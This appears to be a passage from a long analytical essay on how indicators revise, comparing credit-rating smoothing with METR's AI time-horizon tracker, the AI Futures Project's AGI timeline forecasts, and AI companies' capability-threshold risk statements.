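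Altman and Rijken found a similar benefit from combining a slow grade with a fast one. Over three years, S&P's grades had an accuracy ratio of 73.0% and a model using public data had 72.6%. Averaging the two gave 75.9%.

### Enron and the 2007–08 crisis

The agencies kept the energy company Enron at investment grade until 28 November 2001, four days before it filed for bankruptcy. According to Cooper's *Berating raters*, critics attacked them for giving no real warning about Enron or the telecoms company WorldCom, then complained the following year that they reacted too fast. In 2007 and 2008 the agencies downgraded large numbers of mortgage-backed securities, many of which had held the top grade.

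Critics argue that smoothing makes such collapses worse, because the agency holds back bad news until it has to release it all at once. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher find in *Rating Through-the-Cycle* that smoothed ratings are steadier at first but prone to "cliff effects", or sudden large downgrades, because the agencies delay changes. The downgrades also come at a bad time for investors, since many borrowers cross the junk line together in a crisis and funds with the same rule all have to sell.

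But smoothing alone can't account for the size of the falls. If S&P acts once a company's quality is 1.8 notches from its grade, the policy can hide a gap of about two notches. A security that drops from AAA to junk falls at least ten. The larger error was in the original grade, because the models behind it underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. The agencies also had a motive to grade generously, since the borrowers they grade pay them. According to a notice in Cantor and Mann's study, Moody's charged up to $2.4 million for a rating. In 2013 the US Department of Justice sued S&P, alleging that it had fraudulently inflated its grades for mortgage-backed securities.

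Ordinary corporate ratings are a useful comparison because the agencies smooth them too. DeHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, notes that separate departments produce these ratings under different incentives, and finds that their relative accuracy rose during the crisis. If smoothing had been the main problem, corporate ratings should have suffered as well. But relative accuracy only measures whether the agencies ranked companies correctly, so it would miss a delay that affected every company's rating equally.

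Enron is a less clear case. Its accounts hid much of its debt, so a faster rating based on them would also have been wrong. But its share price had been collapsing for weeks, and a less cautious agency might have acted on that.

### Lessons for AI indicators

AI companies that promise stronger safeguards at a capability threshold have tied a rule to a grade. Such a rule puts pressure on whoever assigns the grade not to change it, as investors' rules did at Moody's. The remedy is to put the delay into the rule, so that the grade can change with the evidence. A fund could give its manager three months to sell a downgraded bond, and an AI company could keep safeguards in place for a fixed period after a reading falls.

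Credit ratings also show why smoothing is risky when the publisher has an interest in the result. A delayed downgrade benefits the borrower who pays for the rating, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency delayed it out of caution or as a favour. The measured delays don't suggest that favours were the main cause, since S&P was slower to upgrade than to downgrade. AI companies that grade their own models have an even more direct interest in the result.

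The two-speed design is the most useful part to copy. An AI evaluator could keep its formal risk level steady and announce a review, with a deadline, as soon as a test result casts doubt on that level. Readers could then apply the cost-loss rule to the review itself. If 61% of reviews end in a higher risk level, anyone whose decision threshold is below 61% should take precautions when the review opens. A rating agency's outlook gives the direction of a likely change but not its size. An AI evaluator could avoid this weakness by also publishing its current estimate.

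The case for a slow-moving indicator is weaker for AI than for bonds. An investor who thinks a rating is out of date can look at the bond's price, which changes all day. Moody's found that its customers wanted ratings to be a counterweight to these volatile prices. No comparable market tracks the danger of a particular AI model, so if the main indicator is slow, most readers have nothing faster to consult.

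Ratings also mainly rank borrowers against one another. In Competition Policy International, the head of Moody's research on rating performance writes that the agency puts most emphasis on the accuracy of this ranking and on stability. A ranking can stay correct while every borrower becomes riskier. An AI capability threshold is an absolute level, so an indicator that ranked models perfectly could still fail to show when all the leading models crossed it.

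Waiting is also more useful for credit ratings than for AI risk indicators. Credit quality moves in cycles of about four years, so a bad reading may reverse while an agency waits, but a jump caused by a stronger AI model seldom reverses. Agencies' fear that a downgrade could cause a default doesn't apply to AI indicators either, because a warning about an AI model is more likely to prompt safeguards than to cause the harm.

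Finally, agencies can check their signals against hundreds of defaults, which is how Hamilton worked out that a review was equivalent to a rating difference of about two notches. An AI evaluator would start without such a record. When it opens a review, it could at least state how likely it thinks a change of level is, and later publish how often its reviews ended in a change.

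## METR's time-horizon tracker and its corrections

METR doesn't smooth its time horizons, and it publishes enough detail for outsiders to trace most revisions to a cause. This makes the time horizons a good test of what smoothing would have done.

### From test results to a time horizon

From January 2026 until its November update, METR measured time horizons with a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR times paid professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that 29% of the tasks have no usable human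 times. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate.

Each AI model then tries each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a human,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model passes 80% of tasks that take about 70 minutes, 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

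The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

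METR computes a confidence interval by recalculating the horizon on many artificial test suites. It makes each one by drawing groups of related tasks at random from the real suite, with repeats allowed, then drawing tasks within each group and attempts at each task. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A wide interval therefore mostly means that the horizon estimate depends heavily on which tasks METR included.

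### Noise in the reading for Opus 4.5

In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main designers wrote in a METR note on its limitations that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

Running the model again and averaging the results would do little to reduce this uncertainty, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks and stays the same however often METR repeats the test. When METR changed its testing software and reran Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, the estimate fell by only 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate moved more, from 122 minutes to 164, but that change is still small compared with the intervals. The filtering rule from the introduction assumed that the old and new readings had independent errors, but two readings on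 the same tasks do not.

Because the models share the same tasks, a suite that overstates one model's time horizon will often overstate the next one's too, so METR considers the difference between two models somewhat more certain than their separate intervals suggest. The designer still saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### A mistake in the arithmetic

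On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. Its program included a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the shorter tasks, so that part of its curve is well established. If the curve then descends too gently, it crosses 50% too far to the right, making the horizon too long. For weak models, the penalty tended to make the horizon too short.

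Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed four times out of five. The correction made the strongest models look less capable on long tasks and more reliable on short ones. Readers who saw only the headline 50% figure would have missed the improvement on short tasks.

### A new set of tasks

METR changed its method in version 1.1, released on 29 January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The estimated horizons of the models METR retested changed even though the models were the same.

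| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 | 1,268 minutes | 729 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

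Each new horizon was generally within the old interval, so any one revision could look like noise. Together, though, the revisions lowered the horizons of the oldest models and raised those of the newest, which made the trend steeper. Horizons grow about 4.6-fold in a year with a doubling time of 165 days, and almost sevenfold with one of 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity.

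This weakens the introduction's suggestion that a publisher who dislikes jumps could headline the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time robust to errors in the human times, but it is less robust to a change of tasks. The choice of starting year matters even more. Version 1.1 gives a doubling time of 89 days from 2024, 131 days from 2023 and 196 days from 2019, although the last figure uses the old readings for the three earliest models.

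### Opus 4.6 at the end of the suite

The March correction lowered time-horizon estimates by at most about a fifth, so METR's first published estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 can't have been much above 15 hours. Later that month, METR recalculated the corrected figure in several other ways.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected figure | 11 h 59 min |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10½ h |
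| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| Same steepness, β, for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

All of these fall within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one barely does. They are also all lower than the published figure, so the error was probably not equally likely in either direction.

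In the third row, counting every short task as a pass shortens the horizon by a quarter, even though this change can only improve the model's record. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be trivial. A steep logistic curve allows almost no such failures, so the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate them, which lengthens the estimated horizon. For a weaker model, results on much longer tasks would pull the curve back down. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data beyond Opus 4.6's 50% point to constrain the curve.

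A shallow curve also magnifies small differences in success rate. With β at 0.6, raising the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 55% moves the horizon from 12 hours to almost 17. If β were 1, the same improvement would move it to less than 15.

Few long tasks were available to supply that information. According to Cotra, the data included 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculates that about 80% of its time estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. The tasks with the longest estimates are more likely than the others to have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the models that pass them.

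The few public research tasks that account for the drop in the private-only figure show very large gains. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of them and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of optimisation work. If so, the private-only figure leaves out a real strength, but that strength heavily influences the published figure, which readers take as a measure of general software ability.

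### How METR publishes its revisions

METR's tracker page has a dated log of additions and corrections, lets readers switch between the old and new versions, and links to the raw data and code. Anyone who distrusts a revision can rerun the analysis, as ErnestScribbler did and as Nguyen and Fithian did.

The log is less helpful to someone who just wants to know what changed. In the 3 March entry, METR says it corrected a mistake affecting its measurements but gives no old or new values. It also lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an addition in both November 2025 and February 2026, without an explanation. METR probably measured the model first under version 1.0 and then again under version 1.1. Columns for the old value, the new value and the cause would save readers from working this out.

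The list also has gaps. METR says that testing a model takes at least one or two weeks, and that readers shouldn't treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. In August 2026 the page still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A model can't change the record until it is measured, so a reader who takes the record as current may see a steady line only because newer models are missing.

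METR was running out of long tasks, which made these gaps worse. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with the notice about measurements above 16 hours. The point-by-point updates then stopped until the November revision, more than six months later.

METR kept assessing new models in the meantime, but reported its judgments in words. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but judged it to be roughly on trend. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the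 final text. These judgments were probably better evidence than another time horizon from a task suite that had become too easy, but outsiders can't recalculate them.

### What the tracker shows in late 2026

METR's November update put the tracker back in use with much longer tasks. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information.

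The February jump was therefore not a flip-flop. At that doubling time, the horizon would take a little over six months to grow from 12 hours to a 40-hour week, or a little over eight months from 8 hours. Both starting points are compatible with the November level, so the later readings don't show which figure for Opus 4.6 was more accurate.

They do suggest that one reader overreacted to it. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised her guess for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100, if anyone could measure it. A working week is well above her first guess and well below her second. The comparison is rough because the new suite differs from the old one and the year isn't over.

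For the update, METR also tested models on work that a program cannot check. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and applying it to all research work will overestimate these models.

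### Critics of single-point readings

Many of METR's critics object more to what readers infer from its measurements than to the measurements themselves. When METR published GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) treated the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the accelerating trend in the "AI 2027" scenario, which implied four hours by the end of the year. Five months later, version 1.1 raised the model's 50% horizon by more than half. One reading was weak support for the commenter's conclusion, although the commenter was right that four hours was too high, since even Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour in March.

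Readers made similar inferences in the other direction. *METR Time Horizons* took version 1.1 as confirmation that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but acknowledged that the choice of tasks could be responsible. The table of both versions shows that part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a model can gain a much longer horizon by getting a few long tasks right, through luck or training too closely on similar problems. In its private-task check, METR later confirmed that a few tasks can have that much influence, but found no sign of improper training.

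METR's designer agreed with much of this criticism. The January note says that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and that METR intends its error bars to be taken seriously. It defends the long-run rate of growth as the main result, because horizons have risen by a factor of thousands since 2019 and a twofold error in one model's horizon hardly affects the slope. This defence is sound for the whole period but weaker for the last year or two, which contain few doublings and depend on the tasks with the least reliable human completion times.

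Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem that more precise measurements wouldn't solve. They estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

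*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the gap between tests and ordinary work by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Most of this criticism applies to people who extended the chart, and Naam credits METR with trying to close the gap. METR had warned in its own note that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that horizons in some other fields are 40 to 100 times shorter.

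### Whether smoothing would have helped

Smoothing could not have corrected most of these misreadings, but it might have made some of them less likely. Its effect depends on what caused the revision.

The March correction is the easiest case. METR knew the old figures were wrong, and smoothing would have kept the error in the published series for several more updates.

For version 1.1, a publisher who moved only a quarter of the way from the old estimate to the new one would have announced a doubling time of about 157 days instead of 131. Readers would then have expected horizons to grow fivefold in a year instead of almost sevenfold. METR wasn't sure the new tasks measured the same thing as the old ones. That uncertainty is a reason to show both results, as METR did, or to average them according to how much each deserves trust, rather than to smooth the revision.

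Smoothing looks best on the jump to Opus 4.6, but it would have made later figures far too low. Suppose METR had moved its record only a quarter of the way, measured in doublings, toward each new reading. With an old record of five hours and a new reading of 12, it would have published about 6.2 hours, which is closer than 12 to several of the recalculated figures. If we take the May reading as 16 hours, the limit of the suite, and the November reading as 40, the smoothed record would have been 7.9 hours in May and 11.8 in November. Readers would have waited until November for roughly the figure METR published in March, and by then the best models could do tasks more than three times as long.

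METR could have published a lower figure for Opus 4.6 without smoothing. It tested how well different curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, and the most accurate used the same steepness for every model. That curve puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed on 11 of 12 measures that a shared steepness predicts better than METR's original method. One model's results are too few to determine the steepness well, so using other models' results as well removes some of the noise. This filtering would have reduced the jump by more than a third, measured in doublings, while still giving METR's best estimate. However, predicting passes and fails across the whole suite isn't quite the same as locating one model's 50% point.

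A tracker could go further and filter each reading by weighting it against the value the trend predicts. With a doubling time of 131 days, a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 should have had a horizon of about seven and a half hours. If that prediction is typically off by half a doubling and the test by a full doubling, the new reading gets a weight of one fifth, and the best estimate for Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours. That figure is sensible for a company deciding on safeguards, but poor for a chart that people use to judge whether the trend is continuing, because METR would have used the trend to produce it. Forecasters who base arrival dates on the filtered readings would count the trend twice.

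METR should therefore keep publishing each model's unfiltered reading, with its interval, and could add a separate best estimate of the current record. The shared steepness doesn't create the same problem because it doesn't use release dates, so METR could adopt it for the individual readings too.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these jumps by combining many benchmarks, so a few unusual tasks have less influence. However, its scores have no natural unit. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (autumn 2026) reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but a reader can't tell whether two points is a large lead. The breakdown by subject is more informative, because it shows Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

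The two trackers also revise past scores differently. METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model never changes an old one's horizon. An old horizon changes only when METR changes the tasks, retests the model or alters the calculation. Epoch's index estimates model ability and test difficulty together. When a new model's results change the estimated difficulty of a test, older models' scores can shift too, even if nobody has retested them or made a mistake. Readers of such an index need dated copies of the whole table, because the gap between this month's score for a new model and last month's score for an old one may include a revision to the old one.

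## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements, among other evidence, to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. Its forecasters moved their predicted dates later by years during 2025, then earlier again during 2026. They published their reasons, so outsiders can judge what caused each revision.

### The published dates

The group forecasts several different milestones, so a date for one can't be compared with a date for another. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research. Top-expert-dominating AI, which the group also calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

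| Milestone | Forecaster | Successive medians, with date of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (January 2026), mid-2028 (April), November 2027 (August) |
| Automated coder | Lifland | Mid-2032 (December 2025), early 2032 (January 2026), mid-2030 (April), January 2030 (August) |
| Automated coder | Halstead | January 2029 (August 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | About the end of 2028 (August 2026), during 2027 (November) |
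| Top-expert-dominating AI | Kokotajlo | 2028 (April 2025), end of 2029 (August), December 2030 (January 2026), about mid-2029 (April) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland | 2031 (April 2025), 2033 (July), 2035 (November), January 2035 (January 2026), about mid-2033 (April) |

The last figure in each of the bottom two rows is approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues gave only the size of the change, about a year and a half. In November 2026 they gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

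These medians come from wide distributions. In August, Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. A half-year shift in the median is small compared with that range.

The question also changed slightly. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues admit that the group had not been clear before then about whether it was allowing for a deliberate slowdown.

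### What caused each revision

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the "AI 2027" scenario. The group kept 2027 because it was still the year he considered most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying.

Timelines lengthened in the summer of 2025 partly in response to news. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033, partly because the group had corrected its model.

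The biggest change came from rebuilding that model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, and said that modelling improvements had changed its authors' views more than new evidence had. The new model differed mainly in projecting that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo's intuition was that automated coding was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

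The April 2026 revision, of roughly a year and a half, had mixed causes. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four, because of newly tested models, METR's new set of tasks and further analysis. He also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. That removes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings, which would take about six months at four months each, and less if growth speeds up as the group expects. So most of the revision came from the faster trend, and at most about a third came from his change of mind about the requirement.

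The August revision owed more to modelling. Lifland and colleagues added two new ways to predict an automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u is the uplift and u − 1 grows exponentially,

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(u needed − 1) / (u now − 1)]

Kokotajlo guessed that uplift (u) was 2 at the time, that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that u − 1 doubled every five months. On those guesses, an automated coder would arrive in 5 × log₂19, or about 21, months, in May 2028. The group had also calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would bring the date forward six months, to November 2027.

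The revenue, uplift and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the forecasters had chosen the inputs to all three and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Less than three months later, they made their largest revision of the year.

### METR's estimate and the November revision

The main reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

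According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

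From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The surprise therefore concerned the assumption that had lengthened the forecasts most a year earlier. In December 2025 the group had decided that AI would not speed up research much until it could do all the coding, but METR's estimate suggests that AI has already sped up research considerably. The change to the model had looked like an improvement, and nobody could have known that this part of it would soon need revising.

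The more one trusts the estimate, the more it should change a forecast. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.3. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. They settled on "some point in 2027", so they did not treat the 1.7 as certain. But the methods overlap, because several use Anthropic's data or its employees' reports of their own productivity.

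Outsiders can check the reasons for the April revision against public data, but they can't fully check this one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

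### How the press reported the longer dates

The longer forecasts became a news story in January 2026. The AI Futures Project complained about coverage in The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and the magazine Inc. Four of the five had compared 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with a date the new model gave for median inputs. They had also mistaken the default forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

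The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake, according to an author's comment on the post.

Nine months later, on 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) repeated the error in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reporting that Kokotajlo had moved the median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both dates were wrong, and the group had shortened its forecasts twice since January. Voss used the supposed delay, along with arguments from the AI critics Gary Marcus and François Chollet, as further evidence that AGI is not close, but did not use it to question the forecasters' honesty. The article appeared on a minor website, so it shows that the error persisted but not how many people believed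 it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had an answer to such coverage in the subtitle of their April update, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Honest forecasters should expect to revise both ways, but the reminder only helps people who read the update.

Smoothing would have made the January story less dramatic. Suppose Kokotajlo had closed only a quarter of the gap at each revision to the AGI median in the table. The published date would have moved by about eleven months in January 2026, from mid-2028 to about May 2029, and stayed there in April. If the best estimate in November was the start of 2028, the smoothed date would have been about January 2029, a year too late. The series would have been much steadier, but in November, readers deciding how urgently to prepare would have thought they had about twice as much time as Kokotajlo thought they had.

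Smoothing also wouldn't have stopped journalists from comparing a most likely year with a median. The group could have prevented that more easily by putting the same statistic, with its range, at the top of every update. It could also have put the median in the scenario's title, although "AI 2028" would have become outdated too.

### Whether the wider field revises too slowly

The forecasting group Sentinel also recently moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026). A single revision can't show whether a forecaster is smoothing, because the test for predictable revisions needs a series of revisions.

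The AI Futures Project has published a history of its forecasters' median AGI dates, going back to 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland, though the oldest entries use looser definitions. With the April and November 2026 revisions added, each forecaster has changed his median nine times, ignoring changes of less than a year due only to rounding. Kokotajlo moved his earlier four times, then later three times, then earlier twice. Lifland moved his earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier twice. For both, six of the eight revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before.

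Smoothing produces this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of smoothing. If both directions were equally likely, a forecaster would get at least six matches out of eight about 14% of the time. The two series also aren't independent, because Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and influence each other. And the expected revision to a median needn't be zero, even for an honest forecaster.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts from a much wider group with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

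Some of the misses were large. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems.

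Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report that their scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5%. They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

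### Smoothing, shared error or bad luck

Smoothing can't explain most of what Todd found. Todd's first formal forecasts of these benchmarks, made on a forecasting panel in August 2025, were already too low, and a first-time forecaster has no earlier number to stay close to.

A shared error is more likely. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the two. This was a reasonable best estimate, but it was bound to be wrong because progress would follow one trend or the other. Everyone who had forecast a midpoint would then have to revise in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before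 answering. If dozens of forecasts missed because of this one development, they should count as little more than one mistake.

Forecasters also share errors because they listen to one another. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Lifland says his timelines had shortened earlier at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter ones. Considering other people's views usually improves a forecast, but it makes agreement between forecasters less informative.

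Bad luck is harder to rule out. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within their stated ranges, and the other two underestimated the pace of progress. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time.

Better data could distinguish these explanations. If forecasters are smoothing, their revisions should keep going in the same direction even in quarters without important news, and their published forecasts should lag behind their anonymous ones. If they shared an error, their forecasts should start to miss in both directions once they correct it. If they were unlucky, they should miss on unrelated questions no more often than their stated ranges imply.

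So far, the evidence after the correction is mixed. Todd's forecasts became more accurate at the end of 2025, once they followed the faster trend. But Cotra guessed too low in January 2026, when that trend was well known. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a separate mistake. The author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expects it to be faster. One reason was that AI's time horizon on large programming tasks whose results are easy to check was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, while the author had expected it to be four times longer. Several different mistakes in the same direction suggest a more general tendency to underestimate progress.

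Public forecasting platforms could provide the longest series. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 post cites a combined estimate from two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, of a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2030. A single estimate can't show a trend, but these platforms keep dated histories of their forecasts. Researchers should test individual forecasters' histories rather than the crowd's average, which can fail Nordhaus's test for the same reason a consensus of economists can.

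### Quarterly updates and immediate ones

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. The second-quarter update came out on 16 August, almost seven weeks after the quarter ended. The group had been finishing a new scenario and a post about regulation, and changing the model took time. The next update, which the group called "Q3.5", came out early, five days after METR published its estimate on 5 November.

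The August delay probably did little harm because the forecasts had barely changed. A delay would have mattered more in November. If the group had waited until the end of the year, readers would have gone seven weeks without knowing that the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A delay like the one in the summer would have extended that to more than three months.

A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* asked whether readers should be able to see big swings in forecasts well in advance, or whether they could happen suddenly. In an honest series of forecasts, nobody can predict the direction of the next swing, so no update schedule can be timed to catch it.

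A schedule is still useful for small changes. If a group publishes only when something dramatic happens, readers are left with an old number while minor evidence accumulates, and the next revision will look like a jump. The group could also time its revisions for political effect, for example by publishing earlier dates just before a vote on AI regulation. Regular updates make both problems less likely and give forecasters time to check their work. The November forecasters had less time, and they could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had failed. They described that analysis as highly preliminary.

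The group could keep its quarterly schedule but promise an immediate update whenever a measurement falls in a range to which its model gave less than a 5% chance. METR's estimate would have qualified, since Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave it less than a 4% chance. The group would need to choose a few measurements in advance. If it watched ten independent ones each quarter, a perfectly calibrated model would trigger at least one special update in about 40% of quarters, compared with about 10% if it watched two.

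## Risk statements and capability thresholds at AI companies

An AI company that raises its own risk level may have to delay a product, pay for more security or answer to a regulator, whereas an independent forecaster loses little by moving a predicted date earlier. The company therefore has a motive to smooth its revisions. It can do so unnoticed because it also picks the tests, sets the thresholds and words the result.

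### From a test score to a published level

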